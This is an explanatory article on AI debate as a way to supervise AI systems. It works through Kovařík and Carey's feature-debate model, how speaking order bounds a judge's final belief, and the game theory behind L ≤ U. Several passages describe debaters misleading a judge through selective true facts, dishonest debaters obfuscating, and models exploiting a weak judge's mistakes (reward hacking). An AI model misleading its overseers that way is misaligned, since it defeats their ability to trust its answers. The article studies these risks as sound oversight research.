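# How speaking order bounds a judge's final belief in AI debate

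## The debate game: two debaters, a question and a judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems defend rival answers to the same question and take turns giving arguments. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, then decides which answer won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Kovařík and Carey built a simple mathematical model of it in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In that model, two ideal debaters can lead the same judge to different conclusions depending on who speaks first, and the two speaking orders give a lower and an upper bound on the judge's final belief.

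Debate was proposed as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor reliably judge. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling photographs. For others, they can't do the task but can recognize success. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can tell whether the robot landed one, so designers can reward the attempts that people approve of. Irving and colleagues were worried about tasks where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, since people would then approve of a wrong answer as readily as a right one. They proposed having a second system look for the flaw. Its objection may also be spurious, so the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues until the dispute comes down to something the judge can settle. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's announcement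 of the proposal, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a more current example, in which an AI agent completes a research project in the quantitative social sciences and even an expert would have great difficulty judging the full output directly.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a choice of vacation. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of objection and reply out of the very many the debaters could have pursued, and the hope is that strong debaters pick the line that matters. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie",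 which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Some of the evidence on debate is encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Debate can also be used to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. It learned to exploit the judge's mistakes much less than a model trained without a critic. These results depend on the particular models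 and judges. Kovařík and Carey studied debate more abstractly, asking what happens when both debaters argue as well as the rules allow.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey based their model, feature debate, on an experiment in the 2018 paper. Two programs see an image of a handwritten digit that is hidden from the judge. Each program claims a digit, and the two take turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all. Neither can lie about a pixel, but a program defending the wrong digit can choose pixels that mislead. The judge, an image classifier trained on small random sets of pixels, decides which of the two claimed digits better fits the revealed pixels. Feature debate keeps this structure but replaces the pixels with arbitrary facts.

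In this model, a *world* is the full state of affairs that the question is about. It consists of an infinite list of *features*, which are elementary facts that Kovařík and Carey write as numbers between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no fact has the value 1 or 0. The debaters know the entire list. The judge starts out knowing only the *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible combinations of features. The prior is correct because the actual world is drawn at random from that same distribution.

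A question is a rule that assigns a true answer, a number between 0 and 1, to every possible world. Many kinds of question fit this definition. "Is the bridge safe?" has the true answer 1 or 0, a measurement such as a distance can be rescaled to fit the range, and a question with several parts can be split into several debates. Because answers are also numbers, the distance between an answer and the true answer measures how wrong the answer is.

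The game then runs as follows.

1. Chance picks the world. Both debaters see it, together with the question.
2. In the *answering phase*, the debaters choose at the same time the numbers they will defend, a₁ for debater 1 and a₂ for debater 2. They may choose the same number.
3. A fair coin decides who speaks first.
4. In the *argumentation phase*, the debaters take turns. Every argument truthfully reveals one feature that neither of them has revealed before. One argument from each debater makes a *round*, so a debate of N rounds has 2N arguments.
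5. The judge forms a *final belief*, an estimate of the true answer, and the debaters receive payoffs that depend on it.

The alternating format remains standard in theoretical work. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes two debaters who take turns producing arguments c₁ to c₂ₙ for a human judge. In feature debate, the number of rounds represents the judge's patience, and the judge stops listening after 2N facts even if something important is still missing.

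Kovařík and Carey let the judge check any one feature per debate. If a debater misreports a feature, the opponent can point it out, the judge can check it, and the liar receives a penalty. Because this makes lying a bad move, they leave lies out of the analysis. A debater in this model can still mislead the judge, but only by choosing which true facts to mention.

The judge uses Bayes' rule to reach the final belief, ruling out every world that conflicts with the revealed features, keeping the relative probabilities of the worlds that remain, and averaging the true answer over them. The judge in feature debate ignores why a debater revealed one feature and not another, whereas a juror might wonder why the defense never mentioned an alibi. This simplification is open to objection, but it makes the model much easier to solve.

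Such a judge has no aims and makes no choices. It is a fixed formula that turns a set of revealed features into a number. The same set gives the same number whatever order the features arrive in, so first impressions and fading memory play no part. Speaking order can therefore affect the outcome of a feature debate only by changing what the debaters decide to reveal.

### Payoffs and best play

Each debater does well when the final belief lies close to its own answer and far from the opponent's. Kovařík and Carey set the payoff of debater 1 at

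|final belief − a₂| − |final belief − a₁|,

where the vertical bars denote distance. Debater 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose debater 1 has answered 0.8, debater 2 has answered 0.3, and the judge ends at 0.6. The judge is 0.3 away from debater 2's answer and 0.2 away from debater 1's, so debater 1 gets 0.1 and debater 2 gets −0.1. The answer with the higher payoff, here 0.8, wins the debate, and a tie goes to either answer at random.

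The formula does not include the true answer. If the true answer were 0 in this example, debater 1 would still win, and the *debate error*, the distance between the winning answer and the true one, would be 0.8. Feature debate rewards honesty only to the extent that the judge's final belief is close to the truth.

If debater 1's answer is fixed at 0.8 and debater 2's at 0.3, debater 1's payoff rises as the judge's belief rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The payoff is 0.3 at a belief of 0.7 and 0.5 at a belief of 0.8. Above 0.8 it stays at 0.5, because the belief moves away from both answers at the same rate. The debater with the higher answer therefore has an incentive to push the belief up, and the other has an incentive to push it down. If both give the same answer, each gets 0 whatever the judge believes.

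A game is *zero-sum* when the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one gains the other loses. The two debaters therefore can't both gain from a deal at the judge's expense. In the game that Kenton and colleagues use for training, the solver receives a share r of the judge's votes and the critic receives 1 − r. It differs from a zero-sum game only in that the payoffs always add up to one, which doesn't change the best moves.

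A strategy is a plan that covers every situation a player might face. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Some games have many equilibria with very different results, but in a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the same expected payoff, called the *value of the game*. In tic-tac-toe, either player can secure at least a draw however well the other plays, so the value of the game is a draw.

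Kovařík and Carey apply the idea to the two phases in turn. Once the debaters have given their answers and the coin has landed, they move one at a time, as in chess, and both see the full state of the game, including features that the judge has yet to learn. The argumentation phase therefore has a value for each pair of answers and each speaking order, and debaters of unlimited skill can work it out before anyone speaks. This reduces the answering phase to a single simultaneous choice, in which each debater picks a number as an answer, knowing the value of every pair of answers averaged over the coin toss. An *optimal answer* is one that a debater can give in an equilibrium of that choice.

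### A parcel and two transfers

For example, a parcel starts the day in office A. Two transfers between offices A and B are possible, each with an independent probability of 0.1, and each would move the parcel to the other office. Both happen, so the parcel goes to B and then back to A. The question is how likely the parcel is to be in B. The true answer is 0, because the parcel is in A.

The two features that matter here are whether the first transfer happened and whether the second did. The rest of the endless list consists of irrelevant facts, such as the color of the courier's van, which have no connection with the transfers and do not change the judge's belief. They are still useful to a debater because the rules require an argument on every turn, and a debater who would rather not mention a transfer can always state one of these facts instead.

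Before the debate, the judge considers four possibilities:

| First transfer | Second transfer | Parcel ends in | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | A | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| yes | no | B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| no | yes | B | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| yes | yes | A | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

The last row is the actual world, which had a 1% chance of occurring. Kovařík and Carey study the same kind of question with any number of yes-or-no features. The true answer depends on whether the number of "yes" features is odd or even, and each "yes" is improbable in advance.

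Since both transfers took place and the debaters cannot lie, neither can tell the judge that a transfer didn't happen. The judge's belief that the parcel is in B can therefore take only three values, depending on how many transfers the debaters report. If they report none, all four rows remain possible and the belief is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If they report only the first, the second and fourth rows remain and the belief is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. Reporting only the second also gives 0.9. A single true report therefore changes the judge's estimate from fairly good to very bad. If they report both, only the fourth row remains and the belief is 0.

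## How taking turns fixes two values of the final belief

Once the debaters start to argue, they can no longer change their answers, and their payoffs depend only on the judge's final belief. With the answers 0.8 and 0.3, one debater had reason to push the belief up and the other to push it down. Kovařík and Carey show that, for any two different answers, a higher belief never hurts the debater with the higher answer, and a lower one never hurts the opponent. So neither debater can do better than to push the final belief as far as possible in its own direction. Other plans are sometimes equally good. For example, if the belief will end below 0.3 no matter what is argued, the debater who answered 0.8 gets −0.5 with any plan.

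The argumentation phase is thus a contest over the judge's final belief between a *high side*, the debater with the higher answer, and a *low side*, the debater with the lower one. The distance between the answers changes the stakes but not the arguments, so debaters defending 0.51 and 0.5 can use the same plans as debaters defending 0.8 and 0.3. For a given world, question, prior and number of rounds, the final belief depends only on the speaking order, so there are two values to work out, one for each order.

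### Reasoning back from the last argument

The standard way to find best play in such a game is *backward induction*, which starts from the last move. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, apply it to a small game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The player who wants a match chooses first, and the opponent sees that choice. The opponent will choose tails after heads and heads after tails, so the first player loses either way. If the opponent chose first instead, the player who wants a match would always win.

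Longer games take more steps of the same kind. Etessami (2026) describes the general procedure in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, a lecture course at the University of Edinburgh. It starts with the payoff at every point where the game can end. Each position with one move left then gets the payoff of the move that is best for the player whose turn it is. These positions serve as end points for the positions one move earlier, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the start. Ernst Zermelo showed in 1912 that every finite zero-sum game in which the players see everything has a value that each player can guarantee.

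The argumentation phase is a game of this kind, since both debaters know the world and hear every argument. Let b(i₁, …, i₂ₙ) stand for the final belief after the debaters have revealed the features numbered i₁ to i₂ₙ, in a debate of N rounds. If the high side speaks first, best play leads to the *max–min value*:

L = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over i₂ₙ₋₁, min over i₂ₙ of b(i₁, …, i₂ₙ).

In words, the two sides take turns picking features, starting with the high side. The high side tries to make the final belief as high as possible, the low side tries to make it as low as possible, and each anticipates all the later picks. Each pick must be a feature that nobody has revealed yet, and it may depend on everything said so far. Backward induction evaluates the formula from right to left, starting with the last pick.

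If the low side speaks first, the operations trade places, and best play leads to the *min–max value*:

U = min over i₁, max over i₂, …, min over i₂ₙ₋₁, max over i₂ₙ of b(i₁, …, i₂ₙ).

Kovařík and Carey write L with the arrows ↑↓ and U with the arrows ↓↑. The first arrow shows which way the first speaker pushes the belief, and the second shows which way the reply pushes it. L is never greater than U.

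When a debate can end only in a win or a loss, "max" becomes "there is an argument" and "min" becomes "for every argument". In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use this form to define a working debate as one where, whatever the dishonest side says, the honest side has a reply that still leads to the correct verdict. Speaking order hardly matters in their model, because changing it requires at most one more look at the transcript by the judge. But their model lets the designer choose the length of the debate and the judge's rule to suit the problem. In feature debate, the judge always uses Bayes' rule and stops after 2N arguments, so having one argument too few can matter a lot.

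### One round about the parcel

In the parcel example, both transfers happened, and each debater makes one argument in a one-round debate. Because the two transfers are interchangeable, as are the irrelevant facts, there are only two kinds of argument, citing a transfer and citing an irrelevant fact. The table shows the final belief that the parcel is in B for each combination of arguments, followed by the result of the best reply from either side.

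| Opening argument | Reply: a transfer | Reply: an irrelevant fact | If the low side replies | If the high side replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transfer | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| An irrelevant fact | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Suppose the high side opens. It does better to mention the color of the courier's van than to report a transfer. Reporting a transfer would raise the belief from 0.18 to 0.9, but the low side would then report the other transfer, and the belief would fall to 0. Mentioning the van leaves the belief at 0.18. The low side would then raise the belief to 0.9 if it reported a single transfer, so its best reply is another irrelevant fact, and L = 0.18.

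If the low side opens, the high side can always ensure that the judge hears of exactly one transfer. If the opening is irrelevant, the high side reports a transfer, and if the opening reports a transfer, the high side talks about the van. The judge's final belief is 0.9 in both cases, so U = 0.9.

If there were no irrelevant facts to report instead, each debater would have to report one of the transfers, and the judge's final belief would be 0 whichever debater spoke first.

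L and U belong to a particular world, and the same calculation gives other values when the transfers turn out differently:

| Transfers that happened | Prior probability | L | U | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0 |

When neither transfer happened, for example, the low side wants to report one of the non-transfers, which lowers the belief to 0.1. The high side wants to avoid reporting the other, which would lower it to 0. Both can do what they want whichever side speaks first. Speaking order matters only in the last row, a world with a prior probability of 1%.

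### What each side can guarantee

L and U are the results when both debaters play perfectly, but they also limit the result when only one does. In the world with both transfers, if the high side opens by mentioning the van, the belief ends at 0.18 or above, however the low side replies. When the low side speaks second, it can keep the final belief at 0.18 or below by answering a transfer with the other transfer and an irrelevant fact with another irrelevant fact. Because the two guarantees are equal, neither side can guarantee itself a better result. Apt and Simon call a plan with the best possible guarantee a *security strategy*.

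When the low side opens, the high side can guarantee a final belief of at least 0.9 by keeping the number of reported transfers at exactly one. The low side is guaranteed a final belief of at most 0.9 whatever it reports, because no set of true reports takes the judge higher.

A careless debater can end up with less than the guarantee. If the high side opens with a transfer, a competent opponent drives the belief down to 0, which is below both L and U. A debate can therefore finish outside the range from L to U, but only if someone makes a mistake.

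This range is narrower than the set of beliefs the judge could reach. In the one-round debate, the judge's final belief could be 0, 0.18 or 0.9, but the range runs only from 0.18 to 0.9. A belief of 0 requires both debaters to report a transfer, and a competent high side won't report one. One person who controlled both turns could produce any of the three beliefs.

The range also differs from a confidence interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* defines a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure that, over repeated samples, has a 95% probability of producing an interval that contains the true value. L and U involve no sampling. The world, the question, the prior and the number of rounds determine them exactly, and the truth need not lie between them. In the one-round parcel debate, the truth lies outside the range in every possible world.

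### The cost of computing the two values

The parcel debate is small enough to solve by hand. The debaters make six arguments over three rounds, and with 20 features to choose from, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 = 27,907,200 possible sequences. A computer can check them all, but most of that work is unnecessary because the judge in feature debate is order-independent. All 720 orderings of the same six features lead to the same final belief, and there are only 38,760 different sets of six features.

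This allows a shorter calculation:

1. Compute the judge's final belief for each of the 38,760 sets of six.
2. For every set of five, look up the six-feature sets that one more argument could produce. Record the lowest value if the low side speaks last, or the highest if the high side does.
3. Do the same for sets of four, with the other side choosing, and continue down to the empty set. The value recorded there is L or U, depending on who spoke first.

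The finished table has 60,460 entries, counting the empty set, and takes about 333,000 lookups to fill. Different orders of the same arguments share an entry, which saves time, much as chess programs reuse a result when different sequences of moves lead to the same position. If the judge's belief depended on the order of the arguments, the calculation would have to keep the sequences separate. Computing the other value means repeating steps 2 and 3 with the sides exchanged, but the final beliefs stay the same.

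Computing the final beliefs can take more work than the lookups. If all 20 features are yes-or-no facts, six reports leave 14 unknown, so each set of reports can require averaging over 16,384 worlds. Structure in the question may reduce this work. For the parcel, it is enough to track how many transfers the judge has heard about and how many arguments remain.

Alpha–beta pruning, which Etessami describes, also saves work by skipping moves that cannot change the result. Suppose the high side opens the parcel debate and has already found that an irrelevant fact guarantees a final belief of at least 0.18. To rule out reporting a transfer instead, it needs only one reply that takes the belief below 0.18. Reporting the other transfer does this, so the high side can reject the move without checking any other reply.

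These methods only postpone the difficulty. With 100 features and ten rounds there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible final sets, far too many for a table. Chess has the same problem. Etessami estimates that even with only five moves per position and games of 200 moves, the full tree would have 5²⁰⁰ branches. Nobody knows whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that finding best play is hard in debates generally. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using a moderate amount of memory but perhaps taking a very long time, one can choose a fast judge for whom best play in a debate gives the right answer. A fast general method for finding best play would therefore solve all of those problems quickly, and nobody knows such a method. Feature debate is a narrower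 game, so this result does not settle how hard it is to find best play there.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues approximated best play by having programs choose each pixel with Monte Carlo tree search. This method estimates how good a move is by exploring many promising continuations, in this case 10,000 per move. The estimates were still noisy, which favored the liar, who won if any of nine false digits succeeded. Averaging three games for each false digit reduced the noise without changing the game, and raised the honest program's success rate from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels.

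Debates in ordinary language are harder still, because a debater can choose among an enormous number of sentences. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing methods for learning to play repeated games need computing time that grows with the number of available moves, which can make them impractical for such debates. The difficulty may also be greater for one side. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses debates in which one side splits a claim into smaller claims. With little computation, a dishonest debater can choose the smaller claims so that the honest one must solve an intractable problem to find the flaw. Debaters in feature debate reveal single facts and have unlimited skill, so L and U don't account for this kind of advantage. They are best treated as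 results of ideal play, not as forecasts for real systems.

### When there is no best argument

Worlds in feature debate have infinitely many features, and an infinite list of numbers, unlike a finite one, may have no largest or smallest member. Imagine a claim that the judge considers as likely as not, and an infinite line of witnesses who independently testify that it is true. The first is right with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.75, the third with probability 0.875, and so on, each half as likely to be wrong as the one before. The debate lasts one round. The high side opens by reporting one witness's testimony, and the low side replies with the first witness, who is right only half the time and so doesn't change the judge's belief. The belief ends at 0.75 if the high side chose the second witness and at 0.875 if it chose the third. Every witness is followed by a more reliable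 one, so the high side has no best opening and the maximum in the formula for L does not exist.

The usual remedy is to replace the maximum with the *supremum*, the smallest number that none of the results exceeds, and the minimum with its counterpart, the *infimum*. Etessami uses the same substitution to define the value of an infinite game. In the example, L becomes 1, and the high side can guarantee any belief below 1 but not 1 itself. The substitution works for feature debate in general. Flesch and Predtetchinski note that games with any number of available moves have almost-best play if the payoffs are bounded and continuous, and the payoffs of a debate that stops after 2N arguments meet both conditions. Kovařík and Carey write their formulas with maxima and minima, which assumes that best arguments exist. This assumption holds in the parcel debate, despite its endless supply of irrelevant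 facts, because the final belief can take only a few values in any given world.

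## Why max–min is at most min–max, and when this fails

In the parcel debate where both transfers happened, the final belief is 0.18 if the high side speaks first and 0.9 if it speaks second, so each side prefers to speak second. Kovařík and Carey say that L is at most U in every world, and conclude that "the second debater always has an edge", although the edge may be zero. Their reason is a one-line inequality that holds for any function of two variables. The inequality is correct, but a debate differs from the situation it describes in two ways. Applying it to debate therefore takes a short proof, which depends on assumptions about the judge and the rules.

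### The inequality for two choices

Karlin and Peres (2016) introduce the inequality in *Game Theory, Alive* with a betting game called Pick a Hand. One player, Hider, puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right. The other, Chooser, picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. The table shows Chooser's winnings.

| | One coin in the left | Two coins in the right | Lowest in the row |
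|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooser picks right | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest in the column | 1 | 2 | |

Normally neither player knows the other's choice, but suppose one of them must choose openly first. If Chooser names a hand first, Hider uses the other hand and Chooser wins nothing, so the max–min value is 0. If Hider shows the coins first, Chooser takes them, so Hider does best to show the single coin, and the min–max value is 1.

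In general, let f(x, y) be the result when one player picks x and wants f to be high, while the other picks y and wants it to be low. Then

max over x, min over y of f(x, y) ≤ min over y, max over x of f(x, y).

Max–min is at most min–max because any row x and any column y of the table share one cell. The row's minimum is at most the number in that cell, and the column's maximum is at least that number, so every row's minimum is at most every column's maximum. In particular, the largest row minimum, which is max–min, is at most the smallest column maximum, which is min–max.

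So neither player does worse by going second. *Minimax theorems*, a University of Michigan course note, explains that the second player has an advantage because they see the first player's choice and can adapt to it.

Sometimes adapting brings no benefit. Karlin and Peres give this example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Lowest in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
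| Highest in the column | 2 | 3 | |

Both values are 2. The top-left cell is a *saddle point*, meaning it is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Neither player would want to switch after seeing the other's choice, so it doesn't matter who goes first. In a finite table, the two values are equal exactly when there is a saddle point.

### Why randomizing does not help the first speaker

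Karlin and Peres note that the inequality is usually strict when the players cannot randomize. If they can, the gap disappears. Suppose Chooser picks the left hand with probability 2/3. One coin in the left hand then costs Hider 2/3 on average, and two coins in the right hand cost 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so Hider gains nothing from knowing Chooser's probabilities. Hider can likewise keep the average loss to 2/3 by using the left hand with probability 2/3. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem*, proved in 1928, states that max–min equals min–max in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions if the players choose probabilities instead of single actions.

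By the theorem, a player who goes first is no worse off for revealing their probabilities, but may be worse off for revealing their action. The Stanford CS221 lecture slides *Games* illustrate this with a game in which players A and B each show one or two fingers. A wins 2 dollars if both show one finger, wins 4 if both show two, and loses 3 otherwise. If the players commit to single actions, A loses 3 dollars when going first and wins 2 when going second. If they commit to probabilities, A loses an average of 1/12 of a dollar in either order.

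Suppose the high side speaks first in the parcel debate and tosses a coin to choose between mentioning the van's color and mentioning a transfer. The low side hears the chosen argument before replying, so the belief ends at 0.18 if the high side mentions the van and at 0 if it mentions the transfer. The average is 0.09, which is worse for the high side than the 0.18 it can get by always mentioning the van.

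Randomizing would help if neither debater heard the other's argument first. Kovařík and Carey mention simultaneous arguments as an alternative to a random speaking order. In a simultaneous version of the one-round parcel debate, both debaters might name the same feature, in which case the judge would learn only one fact. Suppose they defend the answers 1 and 0, so that their payoffs depend on the average final belief, and that a debater who reports a transfer picks one of the two at random. The average beliefs are then as follows:

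| | Low side: a transfer | Low side: an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| High side: a transfer | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| High side: an irrelevant fact | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The 0.45 is the average of the judge's belief when both debaters name the same transfer (0.9) and when they name different ones (0). When both play optimally, each reports a transfer with probability 8/13, and the judge's average belief is about 0.62, which is between L and U. Debaters who take turns play a different game, and the minimax theorem does not imply that the two speaking orders in that game give the same result.

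### Two gaps in the argument

In the general inequality, x belongs to the player who wants a high result on both sides, and only the timing changes. In a debate, changing the speaking order also changes who supplies which part of the transcript. For one round, the two values are

L = max over i₁, min over i₂ of b(i₁, i₂)

U = min over i₁, max over i₂ of b(i₁, i₂).

The high side picks i₁ in the formula for L and i₂ in the formula for U. Applied to L, the general inequality gives

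L ≤ min over i₂, max over i₁ of b(i₁, i₂).

The right side of this inequality describes a procedure in which the low side first commits to the second argument, and the high side then picks the argument that the judge will hear before it. This value equals U if the judge is order-independent, because then b(i₁, i₂) = b(i₂, i₁), but it can differ from U for other judges.

The rule against repetition creates another gap. The proof of the general inequality uses the cell where a row and a column cross, so every x must be compatible with every y. In a debate, the cells where i₁ = i₂ are missing because nobody may reveal the same feature twice. Restrictions on replies can cause problems. *Harder-Narasimhan games* (Chen and Jeannin, 2023), motivated by a problem in algebraic geometry, studies games in which two players take turns picking elements of an ordered set and one player's pick must lie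 below the other's.

In a small game of this kind, Alice and Bob each pick a number from 1, 2 and 3. Alice has to pick the lower number and wants a low payoff, while Bob has to pick the higher number and wants a high one. The payoff is 1 if they pick 1 and 2, 0 if they pick 2 and 3, and 0.5 if they pick 1 and 3. If Bob goes first, he picks 2, which forces Alice to pick 1, and the payoff is 1. If Alice goes first, she picks 2, which forces Bob to pick 3, and the payoff is 0. The max–min value is therefore 1 and the min–max value is 0, the reverse of the usual inequality. The payoff depends only on which two numbers they pick and not on who picks first, so order-independence alone does not guarantee that L ≤ U.

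### A proof for feature debate

The proof below is not from Kovařík and Carey's paper. It assumes that the judge's belief depends only on the set of revealed features, and that either debater may reveal any feature not yet revealed.

In a one-round debate, let i be the high side's best opening and k the low side's best opening, and let b({i, k}) be the judge's belief after learning both, in either order.

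Suppose first that i and k are different features. If the high side opens with i, the low side could reply with k. The low side's best reply leads to a belief at least as low as that, so L ≤ b({i, k}). If the low side opens with k, the high side could reply with i, and its best reply does at least as well, so b({i, k}) ≤ U. Together these give

L ≤ b({i, k}) ≤ U.

If i and k are the same feature, either side could reply to i with any other feature m, so the same reasoning gives L ≤ b({i, m}) ≤ U. This completes the proof for one round.

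In the parcel debate, the high side's best opening is the color of the van. The low side can do equally well by opening with a transfer. The belief after both facts is 0.9, so the inequality is 0.18 ≤ 0.9 ≤ 0.9. If the low side also opened with the van, a second irrelevant fact could serve as m. The belief would then be 0.18, and the inequality would be 0.18 ≤ 0.18 ≤ 0.9.

The proof also shows why speaking second is never a handicap here. The second debater can still use the argument that would have been the best opening. If the opponent has already used it, the judge has learned that feature anyway, and both debaters choose from the same remaining features.

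For longer debates, the same step works one round at a time. Let S be the set of features revealed so far. Write Lₙ(S) for the final belief under best play when n rounds remain and the high side speaks next, and Uₙ(S) for the corresponding belief when the low side speaks next. With no rounds left, both are simply the judge's belief b(S). With n rounds left, the next two arguments lead to a position with n − 1 rounds left and the same side to speak:

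Lₙ(S) = max over i, min over j of Lₙ₋₁(S ∪ {i, j})

Uₙ(S) = min over k, max over l of Uₙ₋₁(S ∪ {k, l}).

Here S ∪ {i, j} means S with i and j added. Now suppose that L ≤ U for every position with n − 1 rounds left. Let i and k again be the best openings, this time from position S. If they differ, then

Lₙ(S) ≤ Lₙ₋₁(S ∪ {i, k}) ≤ Uₙ₋₁(S ∪ {i, k}) ≤ Uₙ(S).

The left inequality holds because the low side could answer i with k, and the right one holds because the high side could answer k with i. The middle inequality is the assumption about shorter debates. If i and k are the same feature, another unused feature m replaces k, as before. Since the result holds with no rounds left, it holds with one round left, then two, and so on up to N.

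If there is no best opening, as in the example with the endless line of witnesses, the proof still works with openings that come within ε of the best result. It then gives L − ε ≤ U + ε for every ε > 0, so L ≤ U.

The proof doesn't use Bayes' rule or require the judge to have a correct prior. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying a biased judge who starts from the wrong distribution over worlds but updates correctly. Such a judge may end up much further from the truth, but L is still at most U because the judge's belief depends only on the set of revealed features.

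### The value of the last word

The second speaker also speaks last when each debater makes the same number of arguments, but an odd total gives the first speaker the last turn. With three arguments about the parcel, the high side can open with the van and then use its last turn to make sure the judge has heard of exactly one transfer, which gives a final belief of 0.9. If the low side speaks first and last instead, it can open with one transfer and report the other at the end, unless the high side has already done so, and the final belief is 0.

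In every debate of this kind, under the same assumptions, the debater who speaks first and last does at least as well as in the opposite order. If the high side opens with any feature i, an even number of arguments remains and the low side speaks next, so the final belief is at least as high as it would be if the high side spoke next. The high side would speak next if the low side had opened with i instead, and the low side's best opening leads to an equal or lower belief than opening with i. The debater who opens and closes also has one more argument than the opponent, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of speaking last, but it does show that opening a debate is not a disadvantage in itself.

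*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) gives a similar reason why Bob may have an advantage when language models take turns in a debate. He can rebut Alice's final argument, but she cannot rebut his.

### When the first speaker gains

In the game with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the proof fails because the players do not share one pool of moves. Both Alice and Bob want to open with 2, so the proof needs another number that either of them could use as a reply, but Alice can reply only with 1 and Bob only with 3. If both could pick any unused number, the payoff would be 0.5 whoever went first. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with incomplete and differing knowledge as a possible extension of their model. If each debater could reveal only the facts it knew, a fact known to both might be like the 2 in this game, and the first speaker might gain by using it.

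First-mover advantages are also common when it matters who made a move. In *Random-Turn Hex and Other Selection Games*, Peres, Schramm and colleagues define a selection game as one where two players take turns claiming elements of a set, and the payoff depends on which elements each player has claimed. In one of their examples, two captains choose baseball teams. Suppose that a team without a pitcher always loses. If only one of the available players can pitch, the captain who chooses first takes that player and wins. If there are two pitchers, a case the paper discusses, neither captain needs to take one until the other does.

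Hex is another selection game. Two players take turns claiming hexagons on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Karlin and Peres prove that the first player can always win. The game cannot end in a draw, so if the first player had no winning strategy, the second player would have one. The first player could then claim any hexagon, ignore it, and follow the second player's winning strategy. An extra hexagon never hurts its owner, so both players would win, which is impossible.

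This argument fails for feature debate, where an extra fact can hurt the debater who reveals it. In the parcel debate, for example, opening with a transfer hurts the high side. A revealed feature also affects the judge in the same way whoever reveals it. If the judge instead believed whichever debater first cited one decisive document, both sides would want to speak first. The belief would end at 1 if the high side spoke first and at 0 if the low side did.

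The inequality can also fail when both debaters share the same facts and the judge ignores who cites them. If the judge's final belief depends only on the first argument, whichever side opens picks the argument that suits it best, and the other side can't change the result. Max–min, where the high side opens, is then the highest belief that any opening can produce, and min–max, where the low side opens, is the lowest. For the parcel, L would be 0.9 and U would be 0.18, the reverse of their values for the judge in feature debate, so the names "lower bound" and "upper bound" would no longer fit.

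Kovařík and Carey acknowledge in a footnote that some realistic debates might favor the first speaker because of anchoring and framing. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a first impression when forming an estimate, and *framing* is the influence of how someone presents a question on the answer. A judge need not ignore every later argument for these effects to matter. Suppose the final belief is a weighted average of two numbers, the belief that the first argument alone would justify, with weight w, and the belief that both arguments together would justify, with weight 1 − w. The one-round parcel debate then has these values:

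| Weight on the first argument (w) | High side speaks first (L) | Low side speaks first (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Anchoring changes the high side's best opening once w exceeds 0.2. Above that weight, the high side does better to open with a transfer, even though the low side will report the other one, because the judge will partly keep the first impression of 0.9. The low side's best opening is the van at every weight shown, though a transfer works equally well at w = 0. The two values are equal, at 0.5, when w is 5/9. Each debater prefers to speak second below that weight and first above it.

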